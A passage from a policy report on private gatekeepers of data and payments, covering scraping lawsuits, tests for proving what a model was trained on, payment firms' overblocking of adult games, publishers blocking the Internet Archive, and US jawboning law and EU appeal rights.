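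Ignoring a robots.txt file probably does not violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on circumventing access controls. Search Engine Journal reports that in December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had broken the law this way, because Ziff Davis had not plausibly shown that the file controls access.

SearchGuard is much more like a lock, and the judge in Google's case accepted that disguising browsers and solving its puzzles by machine could count as breaking one. But in July 2026 the judge permanently dismissed the claim over ordinary results, because links, snippets and facts are not copyrighted works. In November the judge also dismissed the remaining claim, over material that Google licenses from others, because Google had not shown that the owners had authorised SearchGuard to protect it. The Reddit licence was not enough.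 The judge did not rule in either order that SerpApi's scraping was lawful. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, thought the case might be close to its end.

Reddit has done better in Manhattan, where a judge let most of its case against SerpApi and Perplexity go ahead on 31 July, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Masnick (2026), who criticizes the suit in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, points out that SerpApi took the posts from Google, not Reddit, and that Reddit does not own them. If Reddit wins anyway, a site might be able to enforce a refusal to be scraped against scrapers that collect its pages from a search engine.

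For now, a publisher that wants stronger legal protection would be better off putting its articles behind a login or paywall, which is more clearly a barrier to access and makes visitors agree to terms, though it would lose some of the readers who arrive from search.

### Proving what a model was trained on

A holder whose data reached a developer by one of these routes still has to prove it, and the finished model contains no list of its sources.

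The simplest way to test whether a model was trained on a text is to ask the model to recite it. A long exact match is persuasive evidence that it was, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that it wasn't. Meta had trained its Llama models on the thirteen authors' books, yet the authors' side could not extract more than 50 words from any of them, even with prompts designed to do so. The test works on a much more famous book, the first Harry Potter novel. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that one Llama model had memorised 42% of the novel well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time, though some of that text could have come from quotations on fan sites.

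A more sensitive test measures how well the model predicts a text. Training lowers a model's prediction error on the texts in its training set, so an unusually low error suggests that the text was among them. But clichés and legal boilerplate are easy to predict even when the model wasn't trained on them. Duan and colleagues (2024) found that such tests did barely better than guessing in most settings, for models of up to 12 billion parameters. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* cites their work on the limits of examining models alone.

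Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles, and a developer trained on 1,000 of them. The test recognises 10% of the articles that were in training and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

correct flags = 10% × 1,000 = 100

false flags = 5% × 9,000 = 450

More than four-fifths of the flagged articles are false positives. The rates are invented, but they are plausible for a test that is only slightly better than chance. Even the 5% false positive rate would be hard to establish. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that measuring how often a test wrongly flags a text as training data requires the same model trained without that text, which nobody outside the developer can make.

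A canary string avoids that problem if the publisher chooses it at random. The publisher generates 1,000 meaningless strings, hides the chosen one in its pages, and keeps the other 999 secret. Later it tests which string the model predicts best. If the model was never trained on the pages, the planted string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The publisher can therefore tell a court exactly how likely the test is to produce a false accusation.

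Canaries often leave no detectable trace. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) hid made-up sentences, or traps, in the training text of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Traps of moderate length remained undetectable after 100 repetitions. Longer ones, repeated 1,000 times, gave a detection score of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Larger models memorise more, which makes traps easier for the data holder to detect. But developers routinely delete repeated passages before training, and if a trap reaches the model through someone else's copy, the holder cannot tell from it who supplied the text.

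Disclosure laws require developers to describe their own training data. Since January 2026, California has required them to post a summary that includes the data's sources or owners and whether it contains copyrighted or purchased material. The EU also requires a summary. Neither gives outsiders the dataset, and a developer that hid a pirated library would presumably leave it out of the summary. But the developer could later be punished for the false statement, which makes these laws somewhat useful against a large company with lawyers.

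Hausenloy and his co-authors would go further and make developers above a certain size disclose their datasets to an independent evaluator. The evaluator would still have to check that the list was complete. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method in which the developer hands over its data, its code and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier then reruns selected stretches of training to see whether they produce the same changes in the model. This should expose a large false claim about the data, but it is much less likely to reveal a small undisclosed dataset, and the data that biosecurity researchers worry about may be small.

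The most dependable evidence so far is the emails and download records that courts forced the companies to produce. A regulator with the power to inspect records and interview staff could get the same evidence sooner than a private plaintiff. Anyone without that power first needs a suspicion strong enough to support a lawsuit.

### How this differs from moving banks or hosts

Counterfeit pharmacies and Kiwi Farms also found other suppliers when one refused them, but their opponents could see it happen. Researchers identified a pharmacy's new bank by buying pills, and anyone could check whether the forum was back by visiting its address. A publisher has no equivalent test when a developer replaces its archive with an old copy, so it may never know whom to complain about next. Traps such as Reddit's test post come closest, and they work for retrieval because an answer appears within hours.

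PharmCash risked losing its reserve each time a bank closed its account, whereas a developer has to obtain a fixed collection only once. The contest over current news and new forum posts looks more like the one over Kiwi Farms, with scrapers changing their disguises as sites improve their defences.

Punishment also comes much later. Complaints to the card networks usually closed a merchant account within 30 days. Anthropic downloaded pirated books in 2021 and 2022 but did not settle with the authors until 2025, about two years after it began selling its models, and the authors' first payments were not due until late 2026. But Anthropic had $1.5 billion to pay and an American business to protect, whereas the forum's operator had little that anyone could take. Lawsuits should therefore make large American developers more careful about where they get their data. They will do less to deter a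 foreign developer with no American assets, or an anonymous group that downloads the same files and releases a model for free.

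## Lawful activity caught by private enforcement

When data gatekeepers refuse access, they do the most harm to those who obey. A library that identifies its crawler honestly cannot collect a newspaper's articles, which a developer that disguises its crawler may still get. In payments, by contrast, lawful customers have suffered because a firm loses very little by turning them away.

### Why a firm refuses too much

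Suppose a payment firm earns a margin m from each customer and pays a penalty L whenever a customer breaks a rule. If p is the chance that a customer from some group will break one, the firm expects to earn m − pL from each member of the group. It does better to refuse the whole group when

p > m ÷ L

Suppose a firm earns a margin of $50 on each customer and faces a $25,000 penalty for each offender it serves. The threshold is then 0.002, or one offender in 500 customers, because the penalty equals the firm's margin on the whole group. Since serving customers also takes some effort, the firm refuses the group, turning away 499 innocent customers for each offender. The firm's accounts do not include those customers' losses.

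The firm could instead check each customer. If a reliable check cost $5, checking all 500 would cost $2,500, and the 499 innocent customers would bring in $24,950. Checking is profitable until it costs about $50 per customer, which is the whole margin on each one. Overblocking is therefore likely to be worst where each customer brings in little money and a person has to judge whether someone has broken the rule, as with sexual material from small creators.

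### Payment rules for adult creators

The card networks let acquiring banks serve pornography sites that register as adult businesses, on conditions that Mastercard tightened in 2021. A site must verify the age and identity of everyone who uploads or appears in a video, keep proof of their consent, review material before publishing it, and resolve complaints within seven business days. These conditions are meant to prevent real abuse, but they are expensive to meet, and a performer with her own website cannot spread the cost as a large site can.

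Another Mastercard rule, 5.12.7, is much vaguer. It bars any sale that is illegal or that Mastercard, at its sole discretion, thinks may damage its goodwill. PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down* reproduces the rule, whose examples include material that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value". An acquiring bank that ignores a complaint faces significant penalties. Banks can't look up in advance which works Mastercard will find offensive, so a cautious bank has to treat anything sexual as high-risk.

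Even a large business may give in to pressure from financial firms. In August 2021 OnlyFans, a subscription site with more than two million creators, announced that it would ban sexually explicit material and blamed its banks. It dropped the plan six days later, after an outcry and new assurances from the banks. Smaller sellers seldom get such a response. In November 2026 the National Coalition for Sexual Freedom's *Payment Processing Options for Adult Businesses* (2026) still offered guidance to organisations that face discrimination from financial firms.

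### Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 the same pressure reached two PC game stores. Valve's Steam is the dominant one. The much smaller itch.io lets anyone upload a game, and many students and first-time developers publish there.

The dispute began in March 2025 with No Mercy, a game on Steam in which the player plays a man who rapes his female relatives. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, organised 3,463 emails to Steam and a petition with 70,000 signatures. Steam did not act, and the developer eventually withdrew the game, according to *Hundreds of Rape and Incest Games Removed from Steam*, an account by the allied American group NCOSE. The campaigners then sent more than a thousand emails to payment firms, without result. On 11 July, Collective Shout and its partners published an open letter asking PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other companies to stop serving platforms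 that hosted games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse.

Within five days, Steam had banned material that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and it began removing games. Valve said that losing a payment method would have stopped customers from buying anything else on Steam, according to 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*.

Collective Shout says the campaign removed almost 500 games. That is the number of Steam games tagged "rape" or "incest", and players assign those tags, often as a joke. *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago* reports that the group did not answer when 404 Media asked whether any of its members had played the games to check. A PC Gamer journalist found 456 removal records, but most of the offending games appeared twice, and the records also covered demos, add-ons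 and some unrelated games. Steam therefore probably removed well under 456 games because of the campaign.

On 23 July itch.io went much further and hid all its adult pages, about 20,000, from search and browsing without warning their creators. The only game its announcement named was No Mercy, which it had banned in April. itch.io's *Update on NSFW content* (2025) gives the reasons. Steam approves every page before a game goes on sale, so it knew roughly what it had and could pick out particular titles. itch.io had over two million pages and did not trust its creators' tags enough to search by them. It was also too small to "push back", and losing PayPal would have left it unable to pay many creators, including those who had never made an adult game. It hid about 1% of its pages to protect the income from the rest.

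Nobody has counted how many of the 20,000 pages itch.io hid broke a payment rule. Even if all 500 tagged Steam games had also been on itch.io, and every tag had been accurate, they would have made up only one in 40 of the hidden pages.

Some of the people affected had little to do with the campaign's target. Engadget's *VILE* describes VILE: Exhumed, a horror game that its creator could no longer sell on Steam, although Engadget judged that it contained nothing objectionable. A games researcher writing in QBurgh's *Thousands of games have been censored from major platforms* objects that people often treat any game about queer or trans lives as sexual. One developer told 404 Media that many trans and queer creators relied on itch.io for some or all of their income. GamesRadar's *Game industry fires back as certain adult games continue to be delisted* quotes the developers' trade association,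 which complained of harm to makers of legal, consensual material. None of these sources gives a figure for lost income.

Itch.io returned free adult games to its search pages on 31 July, after eight days, because nobody needs a card to download them. The site planned to bring paid games back slowly, and customers could not use the processor Stripe to buy them "for the foreseeable future". It also planned to remove some pages permanently, though people who had bought those games kept their files. PC Gamer's *Free adult NSFW content returns to itch.io* reported that Stripe told the site's founder it could not support content "designed for sexual gratification". A developer whose game includes a love scene would have to guess whether that description covered it.

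The companies all denied having made the decision. Valve said its processors had rejected its policy of selling any legal game, citing Rule 5.12.7, and that Mastercard had not answered its request to talk. Stripe blamed its banks. Visa said in an email quoted by GameGrin that it did not moderate what merchants sell. Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) denied that the company had evaluated any game or required any restriction, and said it allowed "all lawful purchases".

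Most of these claims can be true at once. Mastercard does not need to evaluate a game if its rule against offensive purchases worries banks enough that they act first. But a network that really allowed all lawful purchases would not have that rule, and PC Gamer notes that the removed games were legal in the United States.

### Archives, researchers and small languages

A newspaper earns nothing when the Internet Archive saves one of its articles, so even the slightest risk that an AI company will take the copy is enough to justify refusing the Archive.

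Many newspapers have reasoned this way. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, examined the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites for Nieman Lab, a journalism research group at Harvard. In January 2026, 241 of the sites disallowed at least one of the Archive's crawlers. By May the count was 382, including 342 local outlets. heise online's *Fighting AI training* reported this as a rise of more than 50%. That probably overstates the change, because Deck and Tameez had also looked at more sites and added a crawler name to their list. Some of the blocks may do nothing, because one of the crawlers that publishers disallow is one the Archive says it does not use.

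A few companies made most of these decisions. About 80% of the sites in January belonged to USA Today Co., which owns local papers nationwide. No news publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Archive.

Mark Graham, who runs the Archive's Wayback Machine, summed up his position in the title of his 2026 Techdirt article, *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is*. He told The Next Web that the publishers' reasoning was "unfounded" (*News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*). An AI company could take old articles only through the Archive's website and tools, where it already limits bulk downloads. That is a fair point about where the risk lies, but Google also had a system to stop scrapers, and SerpApi got around it. Publishers with thin profits may not want to depend on a nonprofit's defences.

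The people who lose access are mostly readers and reporters. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter covering several New York counties with few surviving papers, relies on archived articles from outlets that have closed. Mendelson and more than 200 other journalists signed a petition asking publishers to let the Internet Archive continue. The Archive is also helping newsrooms preserve their own work. *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking the Internet Archive* (Slashdot) reports a plan to train 300 newsrooms by the end of 2027. But a newspaper's own archive is a poor check on the newspaper, and an independent copy lets readers see when an outlet has revised a story after publishing it (Fortune, 2026).

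Academics lost access to data in 2023, when social networks began charging for it. In February, Twitter announced the end of free access to its data feed, and its new bulk packages reportedly started at $42,000 a month. By November, a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research had counted 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. AI was only part of Twitter's reason, since Elon Musk first blamed scammers and bots and complained about AI companies' scraping later. Reddit's motive was clearer. Its chief executive said in April that it should not give its data to the world's largest companies for free. The next month, Pushshift and the academics who relied on it lost access to Reddit's data.

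Small non-commercial projects face the same problem with less money. Robyn Speer's wordfreq recorded how often people use words in more than 40 languages. Speer stopped updating it in September 2024, mainly because machine-written text had polluted the web, but also because Twitter's data was no longer available and Reddit's was too expensive.

Common Crawl is the obvious alternative source, but many sites now disallow its crawler too. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* found that 9.5% of the most visited sites did so in 2025, almost as many as disallowed OpenAI's. *terms.txt* (2026) repeats a warning from the *Consent in Crisis* audit that sites cannot use robots.txt to distinguish commercial training crawlers from those that serve research or archiving. A site can name the Internet Archive's crawler separately, but the warning holds for Common Crawl, which uses the same crawler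 to collect pages for universities and AI companies.

Blocking Common Crawl probably hurts small languages more than English. English accounts for over 40% of the archive's pages, while most of the roughly 160 languages it detects have under 0.1% each, or fewer than two million pages in a crawl of two billion. When one English newspaper blocks the crawler, many other sites still repeat what it published. A language with only four or five newspapers has far less repetition, so if two of them block the crawler, a volunteer building a spelling checker may lose much of the recent edited prose. Nobody seems to have measured how much text the archive has lost to blocking.

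### The case for refusing broadly

Payment firms have sometimes helped victims whom the courts had not. In December 2020 the New York Times described women and girls who had spent years trying to get videos of their own abuse taken off Pornhub. Within a week Visa and Mastercard had stopped serving the site, and a few days later Pornhub took down every video from an unverified uploader, which was most of its library. Many of those videos must have been lawful, but the site could not tell which. Lawful uploaders could verify their accounts and post again, while the victims had no comparable way to undo what had happened to them. The card networks' refusal harmed verified performers, who lost card sales although they had done what the site asked.

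The case for broad refusal is weaker for the games, because their characters are fictional. 404 Media's *Credit card companies are hurting the future of video games* contrasts them with Civitai, where people were making sexual images of real women. NCOSE argues that the games harm women indirectly. It cites a study in which adolescents who watched violent pornography were six times as likely to become sexually aggressive, and an experiment in which games that degraded women made male players more accepting of myths about rape. The first finding may partly reflect which adolescents seek out such material, and the experiment measured attitudes shortly after playing, so neither shows that hiding 20,000 pages protected anyone.

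Caitlin Roper of Collective Shout told TweakTown that losing access to rape games is "a minor inconvenience, not a violation of a person's rights". That seems right for someone who wanted to buy No Mercy, but it does not address the loss to the developer whose unrelated game disappeared in the same week.

A firm with broad powers may still not use them against the worst offenders. Tusikov's *Defunding Hate* (2019) studied how PayPal treated American hate groups. PayPal dropped 34 of them after the white supremacist march in Charlottesville in August 2017, but kept others that campaigners considered among the most active. It continued to serve Gab, a social network popular with white supremacists, for fourteen months after Google removed Gab's app. PayPal announced that it would stop only after a man who had posted on Gab killed eleven people at a Pittsburgh synagogue. Tusikov acknowledges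 that PayPal may have been closing other accounts quietly.

Even when the victims are real and the firm acts, the relief may not last. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes earlier research which found that cutting off payments or advertising had limited deterrent effects and that users often moved to sites with weaker rules. A woman still gains something when the largest site deletes her video, because fewer people will come across it.

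Defenders also say that a firm can correct its mistakes. OnlyFans did so in six days and itch.io partly did so in eight, but Civitai went almost five months without card payments and lost half its buyers. Blocking an archive can do permanent damage. If a local paper blocks the Internet Archive for two years and then goes bankrupt, any articles from that period that nobody saved are lost, even if the block is later lifted.

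### Rules that catch fewer lawful users

The easiest improvement is to target enforcement more narrowly. Suppose a firm has 10,000 customers, 20 of whom will break a rule. At that rate of one in 500, on the earlier figures, the firm refuses them all, including 9,980 innocent ones. If it can tell that all 20 belong to a category of 500 customers, it will refuse only that category and turn away 480 innocent ones. A firm can sort customers this way when a rule depends on a fact it can check, such as whether a real person consented to appear, but not when the rule forbids damaging a card company's goodwill. The complaints about counterfeit software were narrow in this sense, because each named one merchant and included proof of a purchase.

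Plunkett (2026), in *Steam Is Asking Australians To Verify They're Adults*, reports that Steam asks Australians to prove their age by linking a credit card, which millions of Australian adults do not have. Keeping children away from violent pornography was one of Collective Shout's better arguments, and an age check excludes fewer people than deleting a game for everyone. But a credit card is a poor test of age, because it excludes adults who don't have one because they are poor or prefer debit cards.

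A second improvement is to make wrongful refusal cost something. At present it usually costs nothing, and Tusikov notes that PayPal's terms let it drop a customer at any time without notice or liability. If a firm had to pay w to each innocent customer it refused, it would refuse a group only when

p > (m + w) ÷ (L + w)

With w at $50, the threshold doubles from one offender in 500 to about one in 250. At $450, it is about one in 50. Halving the penalty L would also double the original threshold, but would weaken the firm's reason to stop real offenders. Compensation is difficult too, because someone has to decide which refusals were wrongful, and a bank might stop opening accounts for adult businesses altogether.

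For data, the nearest equivalent is a duty to give access. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to let qualified researchers study their public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to do so. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) argues for a broader American right to use any software to access one's own data and the systems one depends on. Boulos works for a company that makes AI agents and would benefit from such a right. The proposal would do more for someone whose agent is blocked by Amazon than for a historian looking for old newspapers.

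Archives and researchers need separate treatment, and some publishers have shown that this is possible. The Guardian worked out limits on access with the Internet Archive instead of simply blocking it. Other newspapers could let the Archive save their articles immediately but display them only after a year, when they have less commercial value. Common Crawl could run one crawler for research and another for everyone else, so that sites could block only the second.

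Publishers will reasonably ask what happens to copies made for research. LAION, the nonprofit in the German photographer's case, assembled its datasets for research, and companies then used them to train commercial image generators. A research exemption will reassure publishers only if the researchers who use it keep the data to themselves, as users of hospital records already do. That condition suits a university studying a few million posts, but it would be hard for Common Crawl to meet because its purpose is to give the pages away.

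## Who instructs gatekeepers, and how their decisions can be challenged

After itch.io hid their games, creators could not tell whom to complain to, because none of the payment firms accepted responsibility. A person's rights depend on who gave the instruction. Someone can appeal against a court order, but may have no right even to an explanation when a company acts on its own terms of service.

The table shows what an affected customer can usually expect in the United States.

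| Who gives the instruction | Notice | Reasons | Where the customer can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legislature or court | Usually | Written, with a legal basis | A court |
| An official applying informal pressure | None required | Whatever the firm chooses to give | A court, with evidence of coercion |
| A private complainant who has an agreement with the firm | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | The firm or the complainant |
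| The firm itself | Depends on its terms | Depends on its terms | The firm, or a court if it broke its contract |

### Operation Choke Point

In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants. Prosecutors sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment processors under a 1989 banking law. In January 2014 Four Oaks Bank, in North Carolina, agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud. The bank could have contested those claims in court, and a judge had to approve the settlement.

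The merchants had no such hearing, because the case was not against them. Many banks took the subpoenas as a warning about whole trades, especially payday lending, which offers short loans at very high interest. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had added to that impression in 2011 by publishing a list of about 30 kinds of merchant it associated with high-risk activity. The list put gun dealers, coin dealers and dating services alongside Ponzi schemes. Answering a subpoena is expensive even for a bank that has done nothing wrong, so cautious banks had a reason to drop lawful lenders too.

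Nobody has established how many lawful businesses lost accounts because of Operation Choke Point. The FDIC's inspector general found in 2015 that the agency had played an inconsequential part in the operation, but that some of its officials had pressed banks to stop serving payday lenders. The FDIC had withdrawn its list by then, and it told its examiners to put any recommendation to close an account in writing. Payday lenders sued in 2014 and settled with the FDIC in 2019 for a statement of its policies and no money. Although the operation began with a statute and subpoenas, the lenders ended up with little more protection than if an official had telephoned their banks.

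### What counts as coercion

Jawboning is government pressure on a private firm to restrict someone when no law or court order requires it. It can violate the First Amendment when it suppresses speech. Three cases set out most of the US law on jawboning.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that wrote to book distributors about titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask how they had responded. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned its unsold copies. The commission had no power to ban books, but the Supreme Court ruled that the scheme was censorship because people do not lightly ignore an official's veiled threat to prosecute them. The case also established that people whose speech is suppressed in this way can sue, which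 is important because firms that give in to the pressure seldom do.

*Backpage v. Dart* (2015) applied this reasoning to payments. Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried ads for sex. He mentioned federal money-laundering law, and both companies dropped the site within days. A federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop threatening them. Techdirt explains that the test is whether an official tried to convince a firm or coerce it, so a threat can be unlawful even if the official has no regulatory authority over the firm. The ruling did not rule out prosecuting Backpage, and federal authorities seized the site in a criminal case in 2018.

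The Supreme Court unanimously confirmed the approach in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court asked whether a reasonable person could understand Vullo's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress the NRA's speech. It let the suit proceed, but an appeals court ruled in July 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

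To get a court order against this kind of pressure, a plaintiff has to show that:

- the firm suppressed speech that the First Amendment protects;
- an official threatened the firm, and did not merely criticise it or ask for help;
- the threat caused the firm's decision;
- the pressure is continuing or likely to recur.

Causation is often the hardest element to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to the Biden administration's pressure on social networks over posts about COVID-19 and elections. The networks had their own reasons to remove such posts and had already been removing some, so the plaintiffs could not trace their harm to particular officials.

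If a firm would have refused service even without government pressure, the customer usually has no constitutional claim against anyone. The First Amendment does not bind private companies, and the Supreme Court has treated a social network's selection of posts as protected speech. A firm that gives in to an official's threat but says it acted voluntarily can therefore protect that official.

### ICEBlock and Eyes Up

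ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people report where they had seen agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. On 2 October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi said that her department had demanded its removal and that Apple had complied. The Associated Press reported that Apple and Google had blocked downloads of such apps within hours of the demand (Grantham-Philips, O'Brien and Chan, 2025).

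Apple gave a different reason for removing the apps, saying it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Pulls ICE-Tracking Apps on Justice Department's Urging* (2025). It repeated this to a lawmaker in September 2026, according to AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026), which thought Apple was never going to admit to yielding to pressure. Reuters' *Apple removes ICE tracking apps after pressure by Trump administration* (2025) reports that Google removed similar apps the same day as Apple and said the Justice Department had not approached it. Google's decision can support either side in a lawsuit. It suggests that a company could have removed the apps on policy grounds alone, but Google may also have seen what was happening to Apple and acted before anyone contacted it.

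Joshua Aaron, who created ICEBlock, sued Bondi and other officials in December 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*, the government replied that Aaron had merely assumed its criticism led Apple to remove the app, and had not separated that criticism from Apple's independent reasons. Aaron pointed to Bondi's own announcement, and also said that officials' threats of investigation had led him to abandon an Android version. By mid-November 2026 the court had not ruled on whether the case could go ahead.

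A related case, which moved faster, involved Eyes Up, Mark Hodges's app that archives videos of ICE operations. The safety argument for removing it was much weaker, because the app does not show agents' current locations and Hodges said his company vetted videos before publishing them. FIRE, the free-speech group that represented him, says Apple had reviewed and approved the app a month before removing it. Facebook also disabled Kassandra Rosado's Chicago group, where members reported ICE sightings. The group had about 70,000 users, according to the Miami Herald.

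Hodges and Rosado sued in February 2026, and Judge Jorge Alonso ruled for them on a preliminary injunction in April. He cited Bondi's boast about the removals and a warning by Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, that the government would prosecute people who exposed agents' identities. Alonso acknowledged that these statements might not be direct threats to prosecute the companies but found that "thinly veiled threats" were enough (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The two sides could not agree on the wording of an order, so he followed the language of *Backpage v. Dart* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Rosado v. Bondi*). In November the government settled and agreed to make the injunction permanent.

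The plaintiffs had unusually good evidence because the officials had publicly claimed credit. An official who calls a company and keeps quiet about it leaves plaintiffs much less evidence. The pressure also conflicted with the administration's stated policy. AEI notes that President Trump had condemned jawboning in an executive order on his first day in office.

The victory had limited practical effect. Alonso's order, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, forbids officials from pressing the companies by any action, "formal or informal", but does not require the companies to restore anything. More than a year after Apple removed Eyes Up, the Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) reported that people could get the app from its website and Google's store, and did not mention Apple's.

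Apple told Hodges that Eyes Up broke its rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content", then rejected his appeal. Courthouse News' *App developers prevail again in class-action against Apple* describes a settlement that required the company to explain app removals better. But an explanation that cites a vague rule and leaves out a government demand gives the developer little to argue against. In a case like this, a firm should have to disclose whether an official contacted it.

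### Agreements with complainants

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) would have let the US attorney general ask a court to order payment firms and advertising networks to stop serving foreign sites that sold counterfeits or pirated works. Its sponsor withdrew it in January 2012, after millions of people joined an online protest. Tusikov argues in *Chokepoints* that a small group of corporations then put much of SOPA into practice through secret "handshake" agreements, with the tacit backing of the US and other governments.

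Tusikov's chapter *Revenue Chokepoints* covers non-legally binding agreements with PayPal, Visa and Mastercard on payments, and with Google, Yahoo and Microsoft on advertising. They work broadly like the complaints that closed the counterfeit software sellers' merchant accounts in 2011.

An honest shop that faces such a complaint has fewer protections than it would have had under SOPA, which would have required a court order that the shop could ask the judge to lift. Under a private agreement, the shop has to persuade a bank that earns little from it and risks a fine by keeping it as a customer. The undercover purchase is good evidence that the shop sold something, but the brand's owner also judges whether the goods are fake, and may have a commercial interest in stopping lawful resale of genuine ones. Because the agreements were secret, outsiders cannot count the mistakes.

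"Much of SOPA" is a fair description of the payment and advertising provisions, but the bill would also have allowed orders against internet providers and search engines. The agreements also partly predate the bill's failure, since the White House had encouraged payment firms to adopt common practices in 2011. Tusikov is right about the loss of public control, though, because voters had no opportunity to read the agreements or object to them, as they had with the bill they defeated.

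### WikiLeaks

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing US diplomatic cables. Amazon stopped hosting the site within days, after a call from the staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, although it said the reason was its terms of service. PayPal then closed WikiLeaks' donation account, citing its policy against promoting illegal activity. Mastercard, Visa and Bank of America also stopped handling payments to WikiLeaks.

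No court had found that WikiLeaks had broken the law, and no official had ordered the companies to act. PayPal cited a State Department letter that called the publication illegal, but the department had sent it to WikiLeaks, not PayPal. When a congressman asked the Treasury to put WikiLeaks on the US sanctions list, which would have legally required American firms to cut it off, the Treasury declined for lack of evidence. The payment companies had already produced much of the same effect. WikiLeaks said in October 2011 that it had lost 95% of its revenue, a figure nobody outside the organisation confirmed.

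WikiLeaks could have tried to sue Senator Lieberman for coercion, but his criticism is hard to present as a threat when the firms say they applied their own rules. The most successful challenge was an ordinary contract case in Iceland. DataCell, a company that collected donations for WikiLeaks, sued Valitor, a payment firm that had closed its account in July 2011. In April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ruled that Valitor had broken its contract and ordered it to reopen the account or pay 800,000 krónur a day (roughly $6,800). Most customers cannot win this way, because payment firms usually write contracts that let them drop any customer.

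### Fair access to banking

Conservative objections to Operation Choke Point eventually became policy. In August 2025 Trump signed an order on fair banking that named the operation as an example of abuse. The order directed regulators to stop criticising banks over "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will embarrass the bank, and to look for banks that had refused customers because of political or religious beliefs or lawful business activities.

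In October 2025, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a rule that would forbid their examiners from pressing a bank to close an account on reputational grounds. In December, the OCC published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted or applied extra scrutiny to lawful businesses such as oil companies, gun makers, payday lenders and adult entertainment. The OCC described the banks' policies but did not say how many customers the banks had turned away.

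When regulators stop considering reputation risk, a bank has less reason to fear them for serving an unpopular customer. The fines in Mastercard's rules and the cost of disputed payments remain, so an adult game developer may see little change. The executive order also does not give a refused customer a right to sue. Enforcement depends on regulators, and a later administration can change their priorities.

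Britain chose a more direct remedy after Coutts, a private bank, closed the politician Nigel Farage's account in 2023. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, a bank must generally give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing a payment account. Ninety days is long enough for most businesses to find another bank. The exceptions include suspected crime, which is sensible for counterfeiters but leaves wrongly suspected merchants without this protection.

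### Reasons and appeals in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that removes a user's material, suspends an account or stops a user's payments to explain the decision to the user, even when it acts on its own policy. The service must give the facts it relied on, the law or contract term it applied, and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether it acted on someone's complaint or on its own initiative.

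Online platforms above a certain size have further duties. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform cannot rely on software alone to decide the complaint. Users can then go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must take part in good faith but does not have to accept the result, and the user can still go to court.

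An app store counts as a platform under the Act, so a European in Hodges's position could have taken Apple to a dispute body. Payment networks do not count as hosting services, so the Act would not have required Visa to explain its decision to WikiLeaks. Cloudflare probably would not have had to give Kiwi Farms reasons either, because the Act puts content delivery networks in a different category from hosts.

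Kausche and Weiss (2024), in *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance*, argue that the Act strengthened the companies it was supposed to restrain. They studied 214 documents on its passage, concentrating on Google and Meta, and concluded that the companies had shifted the discussion from legal liability to a weaker notion of responsibility. Platforms still write the terms of use that determine most removals and hear the first appeal themselves.

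"Capture" seems too strong for a law that allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. But Kausche and Weiss are right that the value of an appeal depends on the rule it applies. If a games store's terms forbid anything a payment processor objects to, a developer can win only by showing that the processor did not object to the game, or that the store ignored its duty under the Act to consider users' fundamental rights.

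### Rights for people affected by a data holder's decision

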